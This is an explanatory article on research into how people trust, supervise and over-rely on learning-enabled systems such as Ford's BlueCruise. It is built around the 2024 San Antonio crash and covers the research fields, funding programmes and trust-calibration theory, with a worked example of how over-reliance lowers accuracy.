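# Human–machine interaction research in the safety of learning-enabled systems

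## Why the safety of systems that learn depends on people

Research on human–machine interaction in learning-enabled systems studies how people use, supervise and misunderstand these systems in settings where a mistake can injure someone. A *learning-enabled system* has at least one component that learned some of its behaviour from data. Examples include a driver-assistance system whose camera software learned from labelled pictures to recognise vehicles, and a diagnostic aid that learned to read X-rays. Engineers did not fully specify how the learned component behaves, and they cannot list every situation in which it will fail. Someone has to notice when it fails, and that is often the person using the system.

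### A car that steers itself

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles an hour (120 km/h). Its driver had switched on BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain motorways, so that drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must still watch the road. A Honda was stationary in the same lane. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or swerved before the collision, which killed the Honda's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

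The Ford driver had time to react. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at that speed. Another driver, some seconds ahead, had steered around it. But in the last five seconds the Ford driver looked at the road only three times, for a total of one second. He spent the rest looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and triggers an alert after five seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarts the count. He had set off two alerts in the previous half minute. In the final five seconds his short glances kept restarting the count, and the monitoring software classed him as attentive.

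The car's role in the crash is harder to determine. Above 65 miles an hour, its cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the sensors can mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking hard unnecessarily is also dangerous. Emergency braking works at higher speeds, but only when the system identifies a hazard with sufficient confidence. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary car in such conditions. The investigators attributed the crash to distraction and over-reliance, and listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the threshold at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped there.

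Nobody can say whether this was a failure of machine learning. The car very probably counts as learning-enabled, since Ford (2020) announced that Mobileye software would help identify what the windscreen camera captures, including for hands-free driving in the Mach-E, and Mobileye describes its field as computer vision and machine learning. But the 65-mile rule was a human decision, and the module that should have recorded how the sensors interpreted the Honda stored nothing from the crash.

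The case does illustrate most of the field's vocabulary. The Ford driver was the *operator*, the person responsible for running or monitoring the system. *User* is the wider word and covers anyone who relies on it. *Trust* is an attitude: the person expects the system to help them reach a goal in an uncertain situation. *Reliance* is what the person does, in this case leaving the watching to the car. The two can come apart, since a tired driver may lean on a system that he does not much trust. *Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right, as a driver does who brakes late because he took a correct warning for a false alarm. (The NTSB uses "overreliance" a little more broadly, for any use of automation without proper monitoring or outside the situations it suits.)

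*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do in the situation at hand. Trust that suits BlueCruise when it is following moving traffic is far too much when it is approaching a stopped car at 75 miles an hour. Trust depends on a person's *mental model*, their working idea of how the system behaves, and the NTSB points out that drivers revise theirs through use. After enough uneventful trips on straight, quiet roads, drivers may conclude that they don't need to watch such roads.

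### What learning changes for the person using the system

A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure can harm people, property or the environment. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, ventilators, adaptive cruise control and diagnostic imaging as examples. No such system is free of risk, so engineers estimate how often each kind of harm might occur and how bad it would be, and they call the system safe when the resulting risk is below what society will tolerate. Engineers have used this method to build some of the most dependable machines. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

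Learned components fit this tradition badly. Four of their properties matter to the person at the controls or the bedside.

**Their errors are statistical.** Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network to reduce its mistakes on the training examples. The mistakes rarely fall to zero, and even a perfect score on those examples would not guarantee a correct answer on a new picture. The best image classifier that the National Academies cite gets 97 per cent of pictures right on ImageNet, a standard test collection, whereas a common requirement for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. The error rates differ by a factor of about thirty million, though the comparison is rough because a car gets many looks at the same obstacle and one bad frame need not matter. The National Academies committee holds that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone.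 Engineers therefore add safeguards around the component, such as radar that can help when the camera fails. In the San Antonio car, the last safeguard was the driver. His job was awkward because a classifier can miss a stopped car even when nothing in it has malfunctioned.

**The internals of learning-enabled systems are opaque.** Engineers can tell that a network picks out informative features in an image, but they have difficulty saying what those features are or where they stop applying. Conventional software starts from a written specification that someone can condense into a manual for users. A learned component's specification is its training examples, which may include a million images, far too many for a driver or nurse to study.

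**Systems that learn are poor at noticing the unfamiliar.** *Distribution shift* is the difference between the data a component learned from and the data it meets in use. The National Academies give the example of a new disease on an X-ray. A good diagnostic system would recognise that it isn't competent to interpret the image, but existing methods have trouble doing this, so the user may get a wrong answer with no warning. Designers reduce the risk by setting an *operational domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight. Ford allows hands-free driving only on stretches of motorway for which it has detailed maps, a restriction the NTSB approves of. But this restricts only where the car goes, not what it meets there, and the stopped Honda was on a permitted road.

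**Their behaviour changes with retraining.** Engineers usually deal with unfamiliar cases by collecting them, adding them to the data and training the system again. A user's experience of the system can then go out of date. According to Fox News' *Ford's AI is teaching the Mustang Mach-E how to drive*, Ford was using machine learning to improve BlueCruise, and the 2023 Mach-E came with version 1.2, which did things that the launch version could not. The San Antonio car ran version 1.0. Anyone who moves between two such cars brings a mental model of the other version, and the shared name does not show that the versions differ.

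### The people around the system

The National Academies place users on a range from the passive passenger to the active controller, such as a pilot. Even a passenger can cause harm by blocking a sensor or knocking a switch, and can sometimes prevent it by noticing a problem and stopping the ride. An operator who is steering or flying has more power to prevent harm by correcting the machine, and more power to cause it by losing track of the situation and doing the wrong thing.

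Supervisors are operators whose remaining job is to watch the machine. They cause harm mostly by omission, when they fail to step in at the right moment. The Ford driver was a supervisor at the time of the crash, but not throughout the trip. The car's records show that he switched several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise, and each switch changed what he had to do himself.

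A diagnostic aid does nothing to the patient until the clinician acts on its advice, so she has more time than a driver to catch the machine's mistakes. But she can still accept a false reading and treat a disease the patient does not have, or overrule a correct one and leave a disease untreated.

The people involved also include bystanders, who never chose to use the system. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in hands-free mode, with an impaired driver, hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia. The crash killed the driver of a car that had apparently broken down and a man who had stopped to help him. All three people who died in the two crashes were outside the Fords. Bystanders also affect the danger. A car parked in a live lane is a hazard with or without automation, and the driver who steered around the Honda in San Antonio then called the emergency services.

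### Who must watch

The levels of driving automation are a standard way of dividing these duties for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, introduced them in 2014, and US regulators have adopted them.

| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing continuous; features such as anti-lock brakes may help | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
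| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, constantly |
| 3 | Drives, in certain conditions | The system; the driver must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives, within a limited area or set of conditions | The system; it needs no driver there |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | The system |

The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the system performs the complete driving task only from Level 3 upwards. Someone watching from outside the car could not tell the two levels apart. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public-education campaign, states that people using Level 2 features are driving even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the wheel, while people using Level 3 features are not driving even though they sit in the driver's seat.

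BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, so its driver has to notice the system's failures, including those the system does not detect. A Level 3 driver may stop watching but must stay available for a *takeover*, the transfer of control from the system to the operator, and depends on the system to request this in time. At Level 4, "system drives, you ride", according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The levels define who has the duty to watch, but not whether an ordinary person can do it for an hour on an empty road.

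### Where the standard process loses sight of people

Engineers of safety-critical systems have traditionally followed the V-model, a sequence that runs down one arm of a V from requirements through design to the building of parts, then up the other through testing to acceptance and maintenance. Each test checks the work at the same level on the opposite arm, and early analysis helps the team find errors while they are still cheap to fix. In many industries, engineers present the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

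The National Academies state that the human role in creating and preventing harm is difficult to capture in the V-model and in DevOps, a newer process in which teams develop, release and revise in a continuous loop. They do not explain why, but the San Antonio crash suggests a reason. The gaze monitor restarted its count after each glance, as its designers intended, and the cruise control was never meant to slow for a stationary car at that speed. Testing either part against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The danger came from how a driver would behave after nearly 12,000 miles in the car, which a requirements document does not settle in advance.

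ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, partly fills this gap because it calls for engineers to consider foreseeable misuse as well as breakdowns. Looking at a navigation screen is clearly foreseeable, but engineers lack a good way to quantify such misuse. The committee describes two lines of work on this problem. One is to model how much a system's safety depends on its operator. The other is to treat the person and machine as a team and assess whether the team as a whole meets the risk target.

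### Three problems

Most of the research concerns three ways in which people and learned systems fail each other.

Misplaced trust is trust that does not match what the system can do in the current situation. In one survey that the NTSB cites, 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 cars as fully self-driving.

*Mode confusion* arises when the operator believes the system is in one *mode*, a state in which it responds to the same input in its own particular way, while it is in another. BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, and it switches from the first to the second by itself if the driver accelerates past 80 miles an hour. A driver who overlooks the new icon on the instrument panel will leave his hands in his lap when the car wants them on the wheel. (The San Antonio driver seems to have coped with this: in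 ten minutes of recorded driving the car twice asked for his hands after such a switch, and both times it detected them within two seconds.)

A person has an unmet need for *explanation* when they lack the information to understand why the system acted as it did or what it will do next. The Mach-E owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system but does not mention that above 65 miles an hour the car will not slow for a stationary vehicle.

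The NTSB's findings give little support to the idea that another sentence in the manual would have prevented the death. Its investigators judged from the driver's long use of the car, and from what he told Ford afterwards, that he knew the system and its limitations. He declined to speak to them, so it is unclear whether he knew about that particular limit.

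## Where the researchers come from and whether they form one community

The San Antonio crash raised questions for several professions. Psychologists can study why a driver watches a screen instead of the road, and interface designers can change what the screen shows. Control engineers would want to know why the car held its speed, and machine-learning researchers would want to know how the camera software processed images of the Honda. People with these backgrounds now work on the same machines, but most come from one of five older fields, each with its own conferences and its own idea of a good result.

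### Five fields and what they count as a result

Human factors researchers study how people perform with the equipment they use at work. The field grew up in military aviation. During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis worked out that American bomber pilots sometimes raised the wheels instead of the flaps after landing because the two controls looked alike and sat side by side. Nuclear power became another main subject after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a control-room light led operators to think that an open valve had closed. Much of this research appears in the journal *Human Factors*. Studies typically report measured differences in performance, such as pilots in a simulator missing fewer warnings with one display than with another. The field has also long studied crews. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces this work to military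 field studies of the 1950s and 1960s, and mentions research on nuclear submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions.

Human–computer interaction (HCI) took shape in the 1980s. According to Xu and Dainoff's *Enabling human-centered AI* (2021), specialists in human factors, computer science and psychology formed the field because the developers of early personal computers had ignored what ordinary users needed. Its main conference is CHI. HCI researchers run laboratory experiments too, but they put more weight on what happens when people use a product where they live or work. The 2022 National Academies committee cites a study by Beede and colleagues (2020) of a learned system for detecting diabetic eye disease. The system was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions, but it proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of local conditions that the researchers discovered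 only when they went there.

Roboticists' usual evidence is a machine that performs a task, such as a gripper that picks up the right object in a given share of attempts. Most publish at large robotics conferences such as ICRA, but those who study human–robot interaction have had their own conference, HRI, since 2006. Some learned early from disaster response that robots rarely work alone. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a "law" named after Robin Murphy, who studies rescue robots. Under this law, any robot in the field will be less autonomous than its designers planned, and people will then lack good ways to coordinate with it. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers searched with drones, and somebody had to process the data by hand after each flight.

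Machine-learning researchers developed explainable machine learning. Its methods show which parts of an image, or which training examples, influenced an output. The 2025 National Academies report mentions a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but had learned to look for snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow lets an engineer discover this. Researchers publish this work at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where papers usually present a method that beats earlier ones on a standard test, which need not involve users. The 2022 committee found that much of the research served the developers of AI systems, and far less served the people who use them in practice. Separate experiments test whether explanations improve users' decisions.

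Researchers in formal methods prove mathematically that software has some property, and control theorists do much the same for physical systems such as aircraft. Control theorists often express safety by defining a set *S* of safe states and proving that a system that starts in *S* never leaves it. For a small drone indoors, *S* might contain all positions below the ceiling. For a neural network that classifies images, a common property to prove is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a chosen image *x* and every image that differs from *x* by no more than a small number ε.

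Conferences such as CAV and HSCC publish this work, and an annual competition compares the tools. The 2025 National Academies committee judged that the methods can handle only networks orders of magnitude smaller than those in current perception software. It also pointed out that the changes that matter in most uses, such as different weather, often cannot be described as simple alterations to an image.

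A proof of this kind covers every case its model describes, which no user study can do, but it covers nothing outside the model. A proof about the San Antonio car would account for the driver's glances only if the model included assumptions about them. Those assumptions would have to come from experiments on drivers, which is the main practical reason for the fields to work together.

### How funding and meetings brought them together

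American research agencies have combined separate fields into a new one before. Around 2000, government advisers urged a national effort to integrate computing with physical systems, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the defence research agency DARPA and several others funded it. This led to the field of cyber-physical systems, which studies systems such as cars and power grids, in which software controls something physical. The 2025 National Academies committee sees this as a model and wants a similar programme for "embodied AI", its term for AI that exchanges energy and information with the physical world.

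DARPA went on to fund two programmes on learned components. Explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, required its computer scientists to test their explanations on people, and DARPA also paid psychologists to study what makes an explanation work. Assured Autonomy, announced in 2017, dealt with proof and monitoring, and the National Academies committee credits it with a pivotal role in verifying systems that contain learned components. The two programmes drew on different specialists, although a car such as the Mach-E could use the results of both. Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers could also talk at smaller meetings, including the SafeAI workshops, which began in 2019 alongside the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the week-long seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

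*Human-AI Teaming* is a National Academies committee report prepared for the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The committee started from the view that people have trouble monitoring complex automation but would still have to manage AI, which would remain unable to operate alone in many complex and novel situations. It set 57 research objectives for the following 15 years, on subjects including trust, explanation, bias and training.

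The committee also criticised researchers for often working in "silos", and said too few programmes train people to be proficient in more than one field. It wanted research teams to combine computer science, human factors engineering, systems engineering and sociotechnical science, which studies how technology and the organisation around it affect each other. It put computer science at the core, because computer scientists create the underlying technology.

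NSF set up its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme (SLES) with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, to develop rigorous approaches to the safety of autonomous systems that learn. It chose investigators through calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. On 26 February 2025, Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, brought them together in Philadelphia with other AI safety researchers. About 80 people took part, and *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports their discussions. They argued for public funding on the practical grounds that companies give safety a lower priority because they find it hard to make money from it, and that academic researchers should therefore take it up.

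The other National Academies report of 2025, on machine learning in safety-critical systems, found "minimal interaction" between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers. Its committee thought that the researchers seemed ready to enter dangerous applications without examining all the risks, and that the engineers were sceptical of using learned models at all. It wanted the two groups to start talking at conferences, in universities and in regulatory and standards bodies.

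### Is it one community?

The best evidence for an emerging community is a passage in *Science of Safe AI*, which predicts that good principles and tools for AI safety will combine ideas from four communities. It first lists human–AI interaction researchers, who find out which safety guarantees people need before they can trust a system in a given use. The others are machine-learning theorists, who design algorithms with guarantees; researchers on foundation models (large general-purpose models), who build safety goals into training; and formal methods researchers, who check that finished systems meet their requirements.

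In defining safety, the workshop participants also distinguished safety with respect to the system's state, to attackers and to people. They pointed out that a system can pass the technical tests and still seem unsafe to those around it. They also wanted to class a model as unsafe if it gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. Their open questions included how to measure safety when trust is involved and people and machines adapt to each other, and how to explain a system's safety to people who understand it to different degrees.

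However, the passage on the four communities describes what the work needs, not who is doing it. The authors call the communities "distinct" and write that researchers are just beginning to address the problem, from their own perspectives. The investigators funded by SLES came mainly from formal methods, control theory and work on cyber-physical systems. The organisers saw that this was too narrow and invited people from other fields, but the fields they chose were machine-learning theory and natural language processing. The three invited speakers named in the report dealt with uncertainty in predictions, with the interplay of data, models and society, and with verification.

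The participants included roboticists who study interaction with people, among them Andrea Bajcsy and Momotaz Begum. But judging by their titles, the sixteen entries in the report's bibliography are about attacks on models, defences, verification and programming, and none appears to be a study of users.

In the report, human–AI interaction researchers also have a narrower task than human factors researchers do. They are to find out which guarantees people want, and others will then supply and check them. In San Antonio, the problem was whether a person would do the job the design had left to him. Elsewhere in the report, the participants argue that designers must expect users to make mistakes and misuse systems, and must ensure that the system does no harm "regardless of user behavior". A Level 2 car cannot meet that standard, because its safety depends on what the driver does.

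Human–machine interaction has even less room in the research agenda of the 2025 National Academies report. The committee lists ten research gaps, which in shortened form are:

1. Tools for specifying what training data a component needs, and for collecting it
2. Benchmark data sets for safety-critical uses
3. Learning algorithms, and theory, for development that works scenario by scenario
4. Ways to prevent or detect the learning of non-causal patterns, such as the snow behind the bears
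5. Explanation methods that work on a large scale
6. A general way to represent uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the path a cyclist will take
7. A general way to calibrate that uncertainty, so that predictions with a stated probability of 99 per cent come true 99 per cent of the time
8. Verification of larger networks, and new approaches to verification
9. Evaluation of whole systems in their actual use, over their whole life
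10. Metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and scenarios

None of the ten gaps on this list appears to be devoted to human–machine interaction. Explanation comes closest, but the committee has engineers in mind and compares explanations to debugging tools. The ninth gap could include people, since a car in use has a driver, but the committee discusses it in terms of machine performance.

The text under the headings goes further and lists user modelling, in which a component estimates what the user knows or believes, as one of five kinds of learned component that need benchmark data. The committee considers this data harder to get than data for the other kinds, and describes how to do it. In the first round, people use a mock-up operated by a hidden human (the "Wizard of Oz" method) while they or others say aloud what they are thinking. Researchers then label the recordings with their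 best guess at what the person knew at each moment. Early versions of the real system produce data for the next rounds. Meanwhile, the designers work through scenarios to find how a user's picture of the system can differ from reality, and shape the interaction so that the two match again. The committee clearly understands that a wrong mental model can lead to a wrong decision, and it treats this as a problem of data and benchmarks.

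The committee meant that chapter to cover research on machine-learning technology, which may explain the list. Its opening chapter calls the design of human–machine interaction "a central challenge" that the human factors and HCI disciplines address, so it may have left the matter to them. But the rest of the report divides the work in the same way. The committee wants a new engineering discipline that draws on machine learning and systems engineering. Its embodied AI programme would unite researchers in AI, machine learning, computer vision and safety-critical systems. When it goes through the V-model phase by phase to show how engineers could build in learned components, it devotes no step to the user.

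The three reports imagine quite different groups of collaborators.

| Report | Fields to bring together | Where users come in |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2022 | Computer science, human factors engineering, systems engineering, sociotechnical science | Throughout, since the person and the machine together are its subject |
| *Science of Safe AI*, 2025 | Human–AI interaction, machine-learning theory, foundation models, formal methods | In the definition of safety and in several open questions |
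| National Academies, 2025 | Machine learning and systems engineering | In user modelling, under data and benchmarks |

The sponsors explain some of this. An Air Force unit that studies human performance would naturally get a report about people, and a programme for rigorous methods would naturally get a workshop full of specialists in proof. But researchers who saw themselves as one community would probably agree more about who belongs to it.

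Xu and Dainoff also treat AI and HCI as two communities, whose members find it hard to collaborate at work. Many HCI specialists join an AI project only after others have set its requirements, so developers can easily ignore their advice. Many also know too little about AI to help much in designing it, while AI specialists may not understand the purpose of HCI work. Xu and Dainoff argue for closer ties in a short opinion article about AI products in general. They see reason for optimism because HCI had the same problem of joining projects late forty years earlier and still became an established field.

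The institutions are more settled on the human factors side. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's main professional body in the United States, has a technical group on human–AI–robot teaming, where members debate questions such as the one in the title of McCarthy's *Tools or Teammates?* (2023). Human factors specialists who work on AI therefore have a community, but it has weak connections to the people who train and verify the learned components.

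The researchers are currently better described as several communities that work on the same machines, connected by a few programmes and individuals. The phrase "emerging community" describes what funders and organisers hope for. This judgement rests mostly on what committees and organisers have written about themselves. Co-authorship and citation records would test it better.

### Teammate or tool

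Researchers who agree that people should be at the centre of design still disagree about the machine's role. Some want to treat it as a teammate, an idea common in defence research, while others want it to remain a tool that a person controls.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland and a pioneer of HCI, wrote in 2020, "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He rejects the old assumption that more automation requires less human control. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 list of ten levels reflects that assumption, since it runs from full human control to full computer control. Shneiderman considers the levels of driving automation misleading because they have the same form. He proposes two separate scales, one for how much the machine does and one for how much the person controls, and wants designers to aim high on both for complex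 and poorly understood tasks. Surgical robots are among his examples, because their automation gives surgeons finer control over cuts in hard-to-reach places.

Not every task calls for both high automation and high human control. An airbag has to act before a person could decide anything, and most people who play the piano want to master it themselves. Shneiderman also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. The Boeing 737 MAX's automatic MCAS system depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make fatal mistakes. Shneiderman's remedy is the interlock, such as the one that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear gauge shows that the plane is on the ground.

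A designer who takes this view will make the automation visible, keep records that investigators can examine after a near miss, and add interlocks against predictable errors. Shneiderman also criticises the name of Tesla's "Autopilot" because it suggests more than the system can do, which may make drivers less vigilant. He objects to "teammate" for the same reason. In a later essay, which the 2022 committee quotes, he asks whether people who expect a perfect teammate will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and suggests terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances".

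The National Academies committee granted that these arguments had merit but kept the word. It defines a team as a group whose members have their own roles and depend on one another to reach a common goal. By this definition, a search dog counts as a team member, and so can an AI system if it takes on a role and acts with some independence, but a soldier's gun, helmet and map do not, however much the soldier relies on them. The committee thinks that animals may be a better comparison for AI than human colleagues, because AI's strengths and limits are so different from ours. Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, made a similar point in the human factors society's discussion, where McCarthy welcomed her idea of treating machine teammates as "members of another species".

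The committee keeps the word mainly because it directs attention to coordination, which takes more effort as machines become more capable. Members of a good team also adapt to changing demands and cover for one another, and designers can draw on decades of research into how human teams manage this. The committee denies that a team has to be a partnership of equals. It thinks the person should generally have authority over the machine, for ethical and practical reasons, and that giving an AI system human-like features is misleading.

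An experiment the committee describes shows what the team view can add. Crews of three controlled a remotely piloted aircraft, and one member of each crew was a computer program. The program could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not give the others the information they needed until they asked, which delayed their work on targets. The people then adopted the program's way of working, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. A test of whether people could read and answer the program's messages would probably have missed this, because the problem was the information it did not send unprompted. The same line of research found that a program that behaved like a well-coordinated team member could subtly coach the rest.

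In the team view, designers should build machines that track their partner's needs, offer information unprompted, and make clear what they are doing and why. NASA researchers have proposed three similar principles: people and machines should communicate in both directions about goals and reasons, the automation should be transparent, and the operator should direct how the two divide the tasks.

Since both sides want a person in charge, much of the dispute is about what people infer from the word "teammate". The committee concedes that current AI falls substantially short of what an effective teammate needs, and that nobody knows whether models of human or animal teams fit teams that include AI. It uses the metaphor to set a target for research. Shneiderman is worried about people who will use the product long before anyone reaches that target, and for a safety-critical system this seems the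 more urgent concern. A driver who thinks of the car as a competent partner has a reason to let it watch the road. This is an argument against using the word in advertising and manuals, but it doesn't show that engineers are wrong to study coordination.

The two views would suggest different changes to the San Antonio car, though the same engineer could make both sets. A designer who sees the car as a tool might start with an interlock, so that brief glances no longer reset the gaze monitor and hands-free steering ends when the driver stops watching. A designer who sees the car and driver as a team might look for the information each lacked about the other. The car gave no sign that it would not slow for a stationary vehicle at that speed, and it did not account for the driver being busy finding a charging station.

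A NATO working group has described human control in terms that suit either camp. As the 2022 National Academies committee summarises its conditions, the person must be free to choose, have the ability and the time to influence the system, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system will do. The Ford driver was free to brake and had time to, but he did not understand the situation because he was not looking, and he may not have known that the car would keep its speed.

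Bruni et al., writing as practitioners who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" because it leaves out the characteristics of the real world, and they propose thinking of the machine as a "sidekick". The proposal may not satisfy Shneiderman, who had already listed "sidekick" among the appealing images that designers might fail to live up to.

The two views also mix in recent design advice. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer fourteen rules for making machines "team players". They drew the rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two groups of practitioners, totaling 21 people, used them to assess real designs. Some of the rules would suit Shneiderman, including that the machine should defer to people and be no more assertive than necessary. The paper also describes technology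 as a tool that supports people rather than replacing them. The evidence is practitioners' ratings and comments, which help show whether designers can apply the rules but not whether the resulting machines are safer.

The two views also do not correspond neatly to the older fields. Xu and Dainoff, who write from the HCI side, criticize current HCI methods for treating machines as assistive tools rather than teammates, but they also insist that humans must remain the ultimate decision makers.

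The choice between treating AI as a tool and treating it as a teammate may matter most in training. Asiala and McCarthy argue in *Team Training in the Age of AI* that this choice shapes how an organisation prepares its people. Someone using a tool may only need to learn its controls and limits. The 2022 committee says that teams have to practise together, and it expects the same of teams that include AI. When the AI is a learned system, each round of retraining can change how it behaves, so its human partners may need to practise again.

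## The case for matching trust to what the system can do

A person using a machine has to decide when to follow it, whether its designers think of it as a tool or a teammate. Human factors researchers have argued since the 1980s that people decide best when their trust matches what the machine can do. On this view, raising people's trust in a system can do as much harm as lowering it.

### Appropriate trust, not more trust

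Muir set out the idea in a 1987 article on trust between people and machines. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) applies it to automated driving and describes the ideal as user trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it performs.

*Humans and automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) defines the use of automation and three ways it goes wrong. *Use* is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that could help. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for how people will then perform, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation.

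False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off on 1 per cent of flights without one. Over 100,000 flights, it will be right 99 times and wrong 999 times. A crew that starts to ignore the alarm has correctly learned that most of its warnings are false.

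The term "abuse" matters because "misuse" and "disuse" both put the fault with the operator. The San Antonio driver's over-reliance was misuse, but Parasuraman and Riley's vocabulary also draws attention to Ford's decision to rely on the driver to watch for stationary cars that the sensors could not reliably identify.

The fullest statement of the position is a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*. They describe how well trust fits a system in three ways:

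- *Calibration* concerns the level of trust. In overtrust, it exceeds the system's capability, and in distrust it falls short.
- *Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. If a diagnostic aid is right on 95 per cent of sharp X-rays and 60 per cent of blurred ones, a doctor whose trust barely changes between them has poor resolution.
- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver with high functional specificity might trust a car to keep its lane but not to stop for a parked lorry. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust would also fall when heavy rain began.

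Matching trust to what the system can do in a given situation requires all three. A doctor may trust the system the right amount on average but too much whenever an image is blurred.

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", partly because trust rises easily for irrelevant reasons. In one experiment they cite, more realistic images made people trust and follow an aid that pointed out targets. In another, pilots were more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. They recommend that designers show how the system has performed in different situations, and that trainers teach its expected reliability and intended use. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better, if people can tell when to trust it.

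### Why trust and reliance can come apart

Lee and See treat trust as part of a chain taken from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Factors other than trust can therefore affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to set it up.

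People also tend to take manual control when they trust themselves more than the machine, and their self-confidence can be misplaced too. Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) found that people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. Kantowitz and colleagues (1997) found that errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where the drivers felt surer of themselves, than in an unfamiliar one.

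What people report can even contradict what they do. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found that people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated aid. A designer who wants to know what users will do therefore has to observe them as well as ask them.

### How reliance affects accuracy

Researchers can measure reliance with two rates. The *over-reliance rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the user accepts, and the *under-reliance rate* is the share of its right outputs that the user rejects.

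In an invented example, an aid chooses between two options, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Its user accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. With only two options, rejecting one means choosing the other, so the user keeps 855 right answers and corrects 30 wrong ones. Together, the user and the aid get 885 cases right, 15 fewer than the aid alone.

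In general, if the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, and the user accepts a share *r* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, then

accuracy of the pair = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

The user and the aid together do better than the aid alone only if the user corrects more answers than he spoils. This user spoils 45, so he has to correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong answers, which means his over-reliance rate has to fall below 55 per cent.

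A general warning to be careful could make matters worse. If it lowered both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, to 85 and 60 per cent, the pair's score would drop to 80.5 per cent, because the system gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. The user needs to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what Lee and See mean by resolution and specificity. The formula also supports their suggestion about simpler systems. An aid might be right only 85 per cent of the time but make errors so easy to recognise that the user accepts just 20 per cent of them. If the user still accepted 95 per cent of its right answers, the pair would score 92.75 per cent.

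Now suppose a hospital buys a different scanner, and the resulting distribution shift cuts the aid's accuracy to 70 per cent while the user's habits stay the same.

| Per 1,000 cases | Aid 90% right | Aid 70% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 855 of 900 | 665 of 700 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 30 of 100 | 90 of 300 |
| Cases the pair gets right | 885 | 755 |
| Answers accepted in total | 925 | 875 |

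The pair now scores 75.5 per cent. If the user would score 80 per cent alone, the aid used to improve his score and now lowers it. With these habits, it starts to lower his score when its accuracy falls below about 77 per cent. A hospital that logged only how often staff accepted the aid's answers would see a modest drop, from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent, while the number of mistakes more than doubled.

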